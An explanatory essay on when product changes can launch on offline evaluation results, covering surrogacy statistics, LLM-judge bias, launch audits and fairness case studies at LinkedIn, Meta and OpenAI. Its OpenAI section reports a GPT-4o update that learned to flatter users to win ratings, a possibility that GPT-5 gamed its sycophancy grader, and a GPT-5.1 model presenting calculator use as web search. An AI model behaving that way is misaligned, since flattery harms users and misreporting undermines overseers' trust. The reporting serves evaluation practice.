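Live experiments are slow, so companies would like to launch some changes on development results alone. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) works out when they can. The usual evidence that a development test is good, such as agreement between an automated grader and human graders, is not enough. An automated grader can agree with people on every answer and still measure something that has little influence on what users do.

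The company needs evidence about the effects of past changes. If changes that raised the development score also tended to raise the live outcome, a new change of the same kind that raises the score will probably raise the outcome too. Medical researchers call this property trial-level surrogacy. They learned that a blood marker can be linked to survival among patients even though a drug's effect on the marker does not predict its effect on survival.

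In LinkedIn's two job-alert experiments, described by Le and colleagues, better grades from a language model coincided with more daily users. That is encouraging, but one or two launches can't establish the relationship or show how often it fails.

Schultzberg's main example is an AI agent that answers customer support questions. The development test checks whether its replies resolve the problem correctly. The live outcome is the share of customers whose problem stays resolved for seven days without help from a person. The company has records of 200 past changes, each with an estimated effect on both measures.

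Random error in those estimates makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Let R² be the share of the variation in true live effects that the true development effects explain. The records will show

observed R² = (reliability of development effects) × (reliability of live effects) × true R²

where reliability is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between changes. In the example, the true development effects have a variance of 4 and the error adds 1, so the reliability is 4/5 = 0.8. The live effects have a variance of 0.09 and the error adds another 0.09, for a reliability of 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 therefore appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team could discard a useful test because its experiments were small. Schultzberg's correction is to subtract the known error variances before calculating R².

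The corrected figures give a prediction for each new change. If its development score rises by x points, then

predicted live effect = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. Suppose the company accepts a 10% risk that a change it launches has no benefit or does harm. The prediction must then be at least 1.28 × 0.22 ≈ 0.28 points, so the development score must rise by at least 2.94 points. The company drops any change whose score falls by 3.02 points or more, because the chance that the change would help is at most 10%. It tests all changes between these two thresholds in a live experiment.

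Under this rule, 14% of changes launch without an experiment, 6% are dropped and 80% still need one. So even a fairly strong relationship avoids only a fifth of the experiments. A more precise development test would help, since halving its standard error would lower the launch threshold to 2.36 points.

The method's results depend heavily on which past changes the company includes. Schultzberg constructs an example with two kinds of change. The development score doesn't predict live results within either kind, but pooling them can produce an R² of 0.81 because one kind has both higher scores and better live results on average. Including only changes that passed an earlier development test can also mislead. In one calculation, the corrected R² was 1 when the true value was 0.6. This is a serious problem in practice because most companies run live experiments only on models that did well in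 development.

The results are less encouraging on the paper's only real data, which come from the news site Upworthy. The site tested different headlines for the same article and recorded how often people clicked on them. Schultzberg took 183 of these headline changes and had GPT-4o mini, a small language model, rate how clearly each headline told readers what they would get. The corrected R² was 0.023. The launch threshold was 134 points on a scale with a maximum of 100, so all 183 changes would have gone to a live experiment.

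The example mainly shows that the rule correctly requires an experiment when the evidence is weak. It doesn't show that development tests are generally useless, because the model rated clarity while the experiment counted clicks, and a vague headline can attract plenty of clicks.

### When the judge is less accurate on one version

Language models now do much of the grading in development tests, and their mistakes can be worse than random noise. In Schultzberg's example, the judge model passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones. If 63% of the old version's answers are good and 65% of the new version's are, the true gain is 2.0 points. When the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the measured gain is 1.7 points, which is too small but has the right sign.

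Now suppose that the judge dislikes the new version's style and passes only 87% of its good answers:

- Old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%
- New version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

The gain of 2.0 points has become a loss of 0.25. Testing more answers would make the result more precise but would not correct the error. Language models tend to favour their own writing, which is one known cause of such errors, so a judge may be biased whenever one of the two versions is built on a model related to the judge.

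The company can fix this by having people grade a sample of answers from both versions, which shows how accurate the judge is on each. If the company knows only that the judge's accuracy differs by at most 3 points between versions, the true effect could be anywhere from −3.8 to +3.2 points.

Judge errors can also create a false effect gap. Suppose the new version raises the share of good answers by 2.0 points for both groups, and the judge is equally accurate on both versions but less accurate on answers to group B, perhaps because they write in another dialect. For group A, the judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones, so the measured gain shrinks to 1.7 points. For group B, with rates of 75% and 90%, it shrinks to 1.3 points. The team would see a false effect gap of 0.4 points. People therefore need to check the judge separately for each group as well as for each version.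 This concern is realistic, since OpenAI's grader agreed with people much better on gender than on ethnicity.

### Auditing changes that launch untested

A company that launches changes with high development scores without running experiments can no longer tell whether its rule still works. It still gets live results for changes with middling scores, but none for the high scorers. If engineers learn to raise the score in ways that don't help customers, the damage will be concentrated among the untested changes.

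Schultzberg simulated a company that considered 150 changes per period and launched about 19 of them on development results alone. After the relationship between development and live results broke down, 31% of those launches, or roughly six per period, brought no benefit or did harm, although the launch rule was meant to limit such launches to 10%. Watching the remaining live experiments revealed the problem in only 1.7% of the simulated runs. When the company also ran experiments on a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have launched untested, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four periods after the breakdown.

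The company has to choose which launches to audit at random, because engineers may pick the ones they already doubt or the ones they are proudest of. An audit need not delay a launch, since the company can compare the new version with a holdout of users who keep the old one. To check fairness, the audits should also report an effect for each group, which requires enough users from the smaller groups. The average effect could look fine even if a long series of launches helped only group A.

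### Whether development gaps predict live gaps

Schultzberg's method could in principle apply to fairness. A company would record how much each past change altered the gap between groups in the development test and in the live experiment, then see whether one predicts the other. No published data set appears to link the two in this way.

Researchers have made this comparison for average results. *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems* (2018) compares predicted and actual gains in a click-based measure across 39 A/B tests. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) describes a method that needs fewer resources. Researchers build one model with adjustable settings, give different settings to random groups of users, and see which development measures predict the live results. A company could start by doing the same with a setting that controls the strength of a fairness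 correction, though the result might not hold for other kinds of change.

Fairness research rarely includes live experiments. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) reports that most studies in the field use only stored data. None of the studies covered by *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey of work on fairness to users, included a live evaluation.

In a few reported cases, fairness improved both in development and in live tests. The method in *Fair-CDA* (2023) improved both accuracy and equalized odds across course suppliers in a development test for an online course recommender. In the five-week A/B test that followed, people clicked on recommendations 6.5% more often, and the paper reports that fairness between suppliers also improved. LinkedIn removed a gender gap from its People Also Viewed recommendations in development and then saw a smaller gap in a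 live test. Both cases are consistent with a useful relationship between development and live results, but researchers are more likely to publish successes, and neither case shows how often development results are misleading.

Collecting better data would be hard because measured effect gaps are noisy. Suppose the true effect gaps of past changes have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and development gaps explain 60% of their variation. Even if the development test had no error, the observed R² would be about 0.33 with 50,000 group B users on each model, and about 0.07 with 5,000. A company would need records of many launches to detect a relationship that weak. Large platforms run enough experiments to try. LinkedIn may already have much of the data, since it has checked a year's worth of its experiments for inequality.

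Until someone publishes such a study, a good fairness result in development is no substitute for measuring group effects in a live experiment. A bad result is more useful because it can justify fixing a model before any user sees it, and an unnecessary fix usually wastes only some engineering time.

### Deciding whether a gap justifies action

A development test can still return a gap that is worrying but uncertain. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?*, propose a rule for this situation, which they call Statistical Actionability. It considers four things:

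- the size of the measured gap
- the probability that the true gap is large enough to matter
- the width of the confidence interval
- the number of relevant cases in the smaller group

The rule also accounts for context, such as how serious a mistake would be. It then leads to one of four recommendations: fix the model, collect more data, monitor the model, or do nothing for now.

Fan and Wang compared Statistical Actionability with a simple rule that acts only on the size of the measured gap. In their simulations, the simple rule raised false alarms in 37.38% of cases without a serious gap and missed 16.05% of serious gaps. Statistical Actionability lowered these rates to 3.68% and 4.79%, and reduced the average cost of decisions by 19.2%.

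The cost figure is difficult to interpret because the paper refers readers to an earlier section for the cost function, but that section doesn't contain it. Part of the improvement may also come from the option to collect more data, which lets the rule avoid a decision in difficult cases. When serious bias was very rare, a version calibrated on other conditions acted too late, and its cost was 54.5% higher than that of the best rule for that setting. This is worrying because ordinary checks are most likely to miss rare harms to small groups.

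Fan and Wang also applied Statistical Actionability to 38 fairness audits of standard research data sets. The simple rule recommended fixing the model in 32 of them. For those 32, Statistical Actionability recommended fixing the model in only 8, collecting more data in 20, and monitoring in 4. It is therefore more cautious about intervening, but these results don't show that its recommendations are right, because nobody knows which of the 38 models needed fixing. Fan and Wang acknowledge that they have no evidence from systems in use.

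The rule sensibly separates the size of a gap from the strength of the evidence, and "collect more data" is often the best advice. But it recommends a fix only when there is strong evidence of unfairness, while a non-inferiority test supports a launch only when there is strong evidence of safety. With only 5,000 group B users on each model, the job-alert experiment would be too imprecise to show whether the gap had widened. A company looking for proof of harm would find none and might launch the model while it collected more data, whereas one that required proof of safety would keep the old model in the meantime. The second policy is usually better for a launch, because the first exposes group B to the risk while the company collects the data.

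## Three launches from development test to release

Companies rarely publish both the development results and the live results behind a launch decision. LinkedIn has done so for two changes meant to make its recommendations fairer, and OpenAI has given a similar account of a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days.

### People Also Viewed

When a LinkedIn member opens someone's profile, a box called People Also Viewed suggests other profiles, ranked by a model. The box is the site's second-largest source of profile views, so members whom the model ranks too low miss many views. LinkedIn checked stored data to see whether the model's scores meant the same thing for men and women, and found a 13.3% gap in predictive parity. Women formed connections more often than men with similar scores, which means the model was ranking women too low.

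Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues first looked for a cause. Women made up 45% of the recommended members in the data, so a shortage of examples probably wasn't the cause, and none of the model's inputs looked inappropriate. The team then used a decision tree to sort the cases into eight cohorts with different prediction errors. The characteristics that best separated the cohorts included the gender of the recommended member and the gender of the person whose profile was open. This suggested that the team might have to use gender to fix the problem.

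LinkedIn uses gender in a correction only as a last resort, because of privacy, legal uncertainty and possible side effects. The team therefore tried several methods that did not use gender. The table shows some of the results on stored data. Accuracy here is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would get 50%.

| Method | Gap | Accuracy |
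|---|---|---|
| Old model | 13.3% | 65.1% |
| Many more inputs, without gender | 13.1% | 66.8% |
| Inputs selected to close the gap, without gender | 10.7% | 65.5% |
| Gender as an input | 2.8% | 65.0% |
| Calibration by gender | 0% | 66.3% |

Adding many more inputs improved accuracy but barely changed the gap, so a team that checked only accuracy would have left the gap in place. Giving the model gender as an input removed most of the gap, but LinkedIn did not consider that justifiable. LinkedIn generally prefers to adjust the scores afterwards, because people can then see exactly what the adjustment does.

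Calibration by gender is an adjustment of this kind. For each gender g and each score s, it makes the score equal to the observed rate of success:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s

Suppose men with an original score of 0.20 form a connection 20% of the time and women with that score 23% of the time. The method leaves the men's score at 0.20 and raises the women's to 0.23. Since it is designed to remove the gap, a result of 0% on stored data is unsurprising. It was harder to know whether the correction would still work on live users.

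In an A/B test, the gap was smaller with the calibrated model than with the old one. Profile actions, such as clicking on a suggested profile, also rose by a statistically significant 2%. The old model had placed some men above women who were more likely to connect, so correcting the order could make the suggestions fairer and more useful.

The correction would also show more women's profiles, and LinkedIn worried that this might expose women to unwanted messages or harassment. The company compared how people responded to invitations and messages from viewers on each version.

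| | Women, old model | Women, new model | Men, old model | Men, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invitations accepted | 20.3% | 23.4% | 21.9% | 25.1% |
| Messages answered | 31.3% | 30.6% | 31.1% | 30.1% |
| Invitations reported, per 100,000 | 4.7 | 4.6 | 8.3 | 9.2 |

Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues concluded from the figures for women that the change had no unintended consequences. They considered the slightly lower reply rate tolerable because women accepted more invitations and reported slightly fewer. The figures for men are in an appendix. Men's acceptance rate rose by about as much as women's, so this benefit was not specific to women. Men reported invitations more often, and the report rate for all recipients rose by 7.7%.

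The published rates have no confidence intervals, which matters most for reports because they are so rare. In a million invitations to women, the old model would lead to about 47 reports and the new one to about 46. LinkedIn would need roughly 360 million invitations under each model for that difference to be statistically significant. The rise among men would be significant with only about 8 million under each, so the data give more reason to worry about men than to feel reassured about women.

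A rate per invitation also doesn't show how much harassment each woman receives. If the new model led to 10% more invitations to women, the number of reported invitations would rise by about 8% even though the rate had fallen slightly. To check for the harm it feared, LinkedIn would have to count reports per woman as well as per invitation.

Because LinkedIn had randomised the viewers, interference may also have distorted these rates. The team acknowledged this and called its analysis a "reasonable heuristic".

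The paper presents the change as ready for release but gives no release date or later results. There is good evidence that calibration narrowed the gap without hurting the product, but much weaker evidence that it was harmless to women. The published results don't show whether women ended up with more connections.

### Representative results in Talent Search

In 2018, LinkedIn tested a different idea of fairness in the search tool that recruiters use to find candidates. It checked whether the top results had the same mix of men and women as all the candidates who matched the search. Geyik and colleagues treat everyone who matches as qualified, so if 40% of the matching candidates are women, about 40% of the top results should be women too, whatever the model's scores.

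The system enforces this by choosing candidates one place at a time. At place k, a group whose target share is p should have at least p × k members so far, rounded down, and at most p × k, rounded up. The rule is:

1. If any group would fall below its minimum, choose the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups in that position.
2. Otherwise, choose the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups that are still below their maximum.

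Suppose the target is 40% women and every man has a higher score than every woman. The old ranking would list all the men first. Under the new rule, men take the first two places. At the third place, the minimum for women is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which rounds down to 1, so the highest-scoring woman goes there. The fourth place goes to a man and the fifth to a woman, and the pattern repeats. If women had the higher scores, the same rule would limit them to two of the first five places.

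Geyik and colleagues proved that the rule always meets every minimum with up to three groups and enough candidates in each. With four or more groups, it can fail. Suppose two groups have targets of 40% each and two others have targets of 10% each. If the best candidates come from the groups with 10% targets, they take the first two places. Both groups with 40% targets must then have a candidate by third place, but only one place is left. A company that wanted to balance combinations of gender and age would need a more complicated rule, and the paper offers one that always works.

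The development evidence came from simulations. For each number of groups from two to ten, the researchers created a million ranking tasks with random target shares and scores, then compared several re-ranking rules. The rule described above stayed closest to the order of the scores. This result and the rule's simplicity made it a sensible choice for gender. But the simulations treated each score as a perfect measure of a candidate's quality, and they could measure only how much the rule changed a list, not how recruiters or candidates would respond.

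The A/B test ran for three weeks and included hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom saw the re-ranked results. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. Geyik and colleagues also measured the skew for each gender:

skew = ln( share of the top 100 results / target share )

The lower of the two genders' skew values in each search, averaged across searches, improved from −0.259 to −0.011. A skew of −0.259 means a group has about 77% of the places it should have, and −0.011 means about 99%. With a target of 40 women in the top 100, those figures would correspond to about 31 and 40 women.

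These results show that the rule worked as designed, but not that two thirds of searches had been biased against women. Either gender could be underrepresented in a search, and the published averages don't show which one usually was. The standard is also very strict, since a list counts as representative only if it meets the minimum for each gender at every place. If half the candidates are women and the order is random, only one list in 32 will meet that standard over its first ten places, so an unbiased model would fail most of the time.

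LinkedIn also checked whether the change hurt its business. It counted the messages that recruiters sent and the messages that got a positive reply, and found no significant difference in either. The paper reports each difference only as "± 1%", with a p-value above 0.5.

That doesn't establish that the change did no damage. If positive replies fell by 1% with a p-value of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from −3.9% to +1.9%. If they fell by only 0.1% with the same p-value, the interval could be a tenth as wide. The published figures are compatible with either result, so readers can't tell whether LinkedIn ruled out a loss that would matter. A non-inferiority test with a margin chosen in advance would have shown whether it did.

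Even a precise result for these measures would show little about the effect on candidates. Suppose recruiters sent 31 of every 100 messages to women before the change. Afterwards they might have sent 40 to women, or scrolled past the extra women and still sent 31. The total would be 100 in both cases. Geyik and colleagues do not report messages, replies or hires separately for men and women, so their results don't show whether the new ranking gave women more opportunities. Because LinkedIn had randomised recruiters, it could at least have compared how many women each half contacted. Hiring can also take much longer than three weeks, so measuring the effect on jobs would have required a longer follow-up.

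LinkedIn launched the new ranking to all users of the tool worldwide. The experiment supported that decision if the aim was to show recruiters a representative list without obvious commercial harm. Two assumptions remained untested. LinkedIn inferred candidates' gender, so some of the lists it counted as representative may not have been. It also used the recruiter's search criteria to define "qualified". If those criteria excluded suitable women, the new ranking would reproduce the imbalance. Behzad and colleagues later audited the search results from outside the company.

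### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users. The case concerns efficacy and conduct, not group fairness. OpenAI wanted to know whether the update made the model more useful, and both the development tests and the live experiment favoured it.

The development tests covered mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI also had safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered deliberate misuse. A model that harmed a well-meaning user by agreeing with everything would have passed them. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, and the company thinks the combination may have caused the problem.

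In the live test, OpenAI tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how much they used ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe the test from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had narrowed many candidates to a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, a version known internally as HH stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return each day.

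This result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update and then judged it by the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win approval through flattery will do well on such a test. The A/B test correctly measured what users liked, but OpenAI treated that as a measure of what was good for them.

Expert testers gave the better warning. They had doubts about HH after a "vibe check", OpenAI's name for the conversations its staff have with each new model before launch. Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and that staff created a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy.

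OpenAI chose good test results over a few people's impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Complaints began almost at once. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the previous version over about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

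Restoring the earlier version did not fully solve the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was also sycophantic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the last couple of updates had gone too far. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. HH was live for only a few days, so it can't explain all of them, and the cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused such a crisis.

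Frequent use may also be a poor measure of success. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied 981 people for a month and found that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Even so, a team can't assume that a rise in daily use means its users are better off.

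### How OpenAI changed its launch process

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B test results were good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some volunteers try certain models early. By the time of GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI also had an alignment evaluation that could stop a model before its own staff used it.

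OpenAI soon began measuring sycophancy at both stages. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on stored conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The development test predicted the direction of the live change and roughly its size. However, OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of grader judged the results, GPT-5 may have learned to score well with that grader as well as to flatter people less.

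OpenAI kept adding tests as it recognised new problems. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, for a model update launched in October 2025, introduced test conversations about emotional reliance on the chatbot.

The incentive that had favoured HH remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and that an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Some subscribers also missed GPT-4o. OpenAI restored access to it after they complained about its removal, then announced that it would permanently remove it from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

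In March 2026, the development test and the live experiment disagreed in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe answers on stored conversations about self-harm rose from 7.7% with the previous model to 10.5% with the new one. OpenAI had chosen these conversations for their difficulty, so the rates are far higher than in ordinary use. The live experiment showed no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm. OpenAI launched the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate why the results differed.

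Both results could be right. A model might handle ordinary conversations as well as before but fail more often in the hardest ones, which are too rare to affect a live average. If 3 in every 10,000 answers were unsafe, OpenAI would have to grade about 550,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 4. The system card gives no sample size or confidence interval for the live result, so its finding of no increase is hard to interpret. When the possible harm is this serious, a bad development result should count for more than an imprecise live one.

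Replaying past conversations through a candidate model lets developers study ordinary use before launch. To test this method, OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and recorded its predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before releasing GPT-5.4. When a behaviour's rate changed substantially after a launch, the replays had predicted the direction better than the difficult test prompts had. However, the largest errors in the predicted rates were around tenfold. OpenAI traced much of the error to differences between the replay system and the real product, and engineers can reduce these differences.

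The method also searches for problems that nobody defined in advance. In replays of GPT-5.1, it would have shown before release that the model sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. A similar search might have caught the flattery in HH, but only if the grader had flagged flattery as a problem.

By July 2026, OpenAI was publishing these forecasts as part of its case for a launch. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) predicted that the main GPT-5.6 model would produce about as much disallowed content overall as GPT-5.5. The two statistically significant changes were a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses and a fall in disallowed responses about mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold without correcting for the number of categories, so either change could be due to chance. It judged the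 rise in sexual content too small to alter the model's overall risk and went ahead with the launch.

One advantage of such a forecast is that the company can compare it with what happens after release. OpenAI could not yet fairly compare its forecasts for the previous model, GPT-5.5, with the live rates, because it had changed its replay system too much since publishing them. It said it would make such comparisons a priority for later system cards.

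## Monitoring after release and what the law requires

A live experiment measures one version of a product, on one set of users, over a few weeks. The product and its users change after launch, so the result gradually goes out of date.

### Why a launch result expires

A model's effect on a group can change after launch if the group's makeup changes, even if the model stays the same. In an earlier version of the job-alert example, half of group B lived in cities, where the new model raised the application rate from 6% to 8%, and half lived in the countryside, where it lowered the rate from 10% to 8%. The average effect on the group was zero. Suppose that a year after launch, 60% of group B lives in the countryside. A chart of the group's application rate would stay flat at 8%, because city and countryside users both apply at that rate. Under the old model, the group would now apply at a rate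 of 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 10% = 8.4%. The new model therefore lowers the group's rate by 0.4 points, more than the 0.3-point loss the company was willing to accept at launch.

Keeping 5% of users on the old model as a holdout would reveal the loss, but slowly. About 5,000 of those users would be in group B, so a single week's comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points, twice the size of the loss.

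Companies also retrain their models, often on data that the previous version helped to create. The launch experiment tested only one version, and later versions may unintentionally behave differently for a small group. Other teams also keep changing the rest of the product. If the job-alert service cut its weekly email from five openings to two, a model that usually ranked group B's best opening third would become much worse for that group.

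### Criteria for a deployed model

A company can prepare for this by writing down four things before launch: what it will measure, the threshold that counts as a problem, the window of time over which it will measure, and what it will do if the result crosses the threshold. The job-alert company might choose these criteria:

| Measure | Threshold | Window | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B's application rate | Below 7.5% | One week | Investigate the cause |
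| Loss to group B compared with the holdout | More than 0.3 points | Three months | Restrict the model to kinds of job where it does no harm |
| Share of group B that gets no alerts because of a fault | Above 1% | One day | Withdraw the model |

The length of the window depends on how noisy the measure is and how much harm could happen in the meantime. With 100,000 people in group B, chance moves the weekly application rate by only about 0.09 percentage points, so a fall from 8.0% to 7.5% is almost certainly real. In a group of 1,000, chance would push the rate below 7.5% in more than a quarter of weeks. The company could use a longer window for that group, but a real harm would then last longer before anyone acted.

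A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, avoids having to choose a single window. It adds up small excesses over a limit until they amount to a problem. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applies this to the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest selection rates. The usual form of the calculation is

new total = max(0, old total + gap − 0.11)

The 0.11 is the gap of 0.10 that many researchers treat as acceptable, plus a little slack. The monitor raises an alert when the total passes 0.1. A steady gap of 0.13 adds 0.02 to the total at each measurement, so the alert comes at the sixth. A steady gap of 0.20 triggers it at the second.

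Narla tested the monitor on models that already had a fairness correction. The correction, from Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit, gives each group its own cutoff score without changing the model. He applied it to models for eight tasks, including predicting reoffending, loan defaults and bar exam results, which gave 21 combinations of task and model. The correction narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 0.2, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been below 0.05.

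Most of the correction's failures on large gaps came from tiny groups. The test data on reoffending included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates depended on them. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people, the correction worked in 13 of the 14 cases. The failures on small gaps are less worrying than they sound, because the gaps grew by only 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 percentage points, and the two larger increases were in gaps between types of business, not groups of people. It still makes sense to check that a gap exists before correcting it.

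A monitor should track each group's rate as well as the gap between groups, because the gap can shrink while the rates are badly wrong. In one study, a model of consumer loans predicted default for the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as for the richest. A fairness correction brought the ratio close to 1, but predicted defaults rose from under 4% to about 40% in every income group, when only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. Part of that rise came from a change in how the software chose cutoffs, and the study did not separate this effect from that of the correction. A lender using those predictions would have turned away far too many borrowers at every income level.

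To test the monitor, Narla simulated a gradual shift that undid 60% of each correction. Nine of the 21 corrected models triggered an alert within two measurements of deployment, because the correction had never brought their gaps below 0.1. Five had met the limit and triggered an alert seven or eight measurements into the shift. The other seven never triggered an alert.

These results show that the monitor works as designed, but not how often fairness drifts in real products. Narla chose the size of the shift and used no live data. Two of the eight tasks also use the same data set, and those two tasks account for all five models that the monitor caught during the shift.

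### An outside audit of LinkedIn Talent Search

When a company monitors its own system, outsiders have to trust its results. Behzad and colleagues tried to check LinkedIn's candidate search without the company's permission or knowledge. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 queries. Some queries searched for a job title in the New York area. For others, the researchers used a language model to turn real job advertisements into detailed searches, then refined them by hand until each returned fewer than 1,000 people.

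The detailed searches allowed a fairer test because the researchers could usually see the whole list and calculate the share of women in it. Women were under-represented in the first 25 places in nearly all of these searches. The shortfall had almost disappeared by about the hundredth place, but recruiters start at the top and may not read that far.

In the 12 searches with the most complete data, the researchers calculated the same measure of skew that LinkedIn had used. LinkedIn had reported an average skew of −0.011 for the top 100 after its 2018 change, close to perfect representation. They found significantly worse skew in the top 25, 50, 75 and 100, and women were always the under-represented group.

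Comparing the top 25 with LinkedIn's figure for the top 100 is a little harsh. If 33% of candidates are women, LinkedIn's rule requires at least eight women in the first 25 places, because it rounds 8.25 down. Eight women would give a skew of about −0.03, so search results could meet the rule and still miss the benchmark. However, Behzad and colleagues also subtracted the skew that is unavoidable because the number of women must be a whole number, and women's representation in the top places still fell well short.

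They repeated many searches over five days to see who stayed in the results. For each group, they calculated a churn rate:

churn = members of the group who have left the top k since the first day / members of the group in the top k on the first day

Women's churn rate was about 7 percentage points higher than men's in the first 25 and first 50 places. A candidate who drops out after a day has less chance of being contacted, so two groups with equal representation every day could still get unequal opportunities. The audit could not tell whether people left because they had found jobs or because LinkedIn had reshuffled the list. LinkedIn's published fairness tests do not mention stability over time, which the company could easily add.

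The researchers had limited access to the tool. They used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version that costs $170 a month, because the full version is practically unavailable to independent auditors. Recruiter Lite showed names only for people within three steps of the account holder, a network they estimate at 4.5 million people. It also limited them to viewing 2,000 candidates a day and did not show who was looking for work.

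The audit can't show that LinkedIn's 2018 correction failed or that the company dropped it. The 2018 experiment compared the new ranking with the old one, whereas Behzad and colleagues saw only one ranking, more than six years later. LinkedIn may have changed the system since 2018, and Recruiter Lite may not work exactly like the full product. The correction could even be narrowing a gap that would otherwise be larger.

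The audit also doesn't confirm that the correction is still there. Behzad and colleagues suggest that it may be, since the gap shrinks further down the list, but the gap would shrink even without a correction. In a search that returns 111 people, the first 111 places include everyone, so the shares must match by the end. The audit is good evidence that women were under-represented near the top of these searches, and LinkedIn could determine the cause by repeating its experiment.

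### Meta's targets for housing advertisements

A legal settlement required Meta to meet numerical fairness targets on its live system and let an outside firm check the results. In June 2022, the US government accused the company of discriminating in how it chose who saw housing advertisements. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms* summarises the settlement, under which Meta also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum at the time, and built the Variance Reduction System.

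The system compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms. The actual audience is the people who see this one. Both are counted in impressions, so someone who sees an advertisement three times counts three times. The variance is half the sum of the differences between the groups' shares:

variance = ½ × Σ | share of eligible impressions − share of actual impressions |

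While an ad runs, Meta's system measures the variance between the audience eligible to see it and the audience that actually sees it, and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to bring the two closer together. If men and women each account for half of the eligible impressions but men get 40% of the actual impressions, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%.

A January 2023 letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sets out the targets. They specify what share of housing advertisements must have a variance of at most 10%, and what share must have at most 5%. The targets rose in three steps during 2023, and Meta had to report every four months. For advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, the final targets and two sets of results were:

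| Measure | Final target | September–December 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of at most 10% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of at most 5% | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Race or ethnicity, at most 10% | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Race or ethnicity, at most 5% | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

The results come from two Guidehouse reports, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published in March, and a second with the same title, published in October. Meta also met its slightly lower targets for advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

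Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, so the match confirms only Meta's arithmetic. Guidehouse tested other parts of the process on artificial data and found that the results were sensitive to how Meta turned estimates of race into labels. The first of these checks also found that, in late 2023, about one in ten samples of the eligible audience contained fewer than three quarters of the users Meta had requested. Guidehouse estimated that this fault could not have changed the verdict.

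Meeting the targets does not guarantee that more people see housing opportunities. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Meta could show an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, and the variance would be zero. The targets also count small and huge advertisements equally, and they allow Meta to exceed the 10% variance for race on 19% of advertisements. In a sample of about 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions, so a company could in principle meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected, though the researchers do not show that Meta did this.

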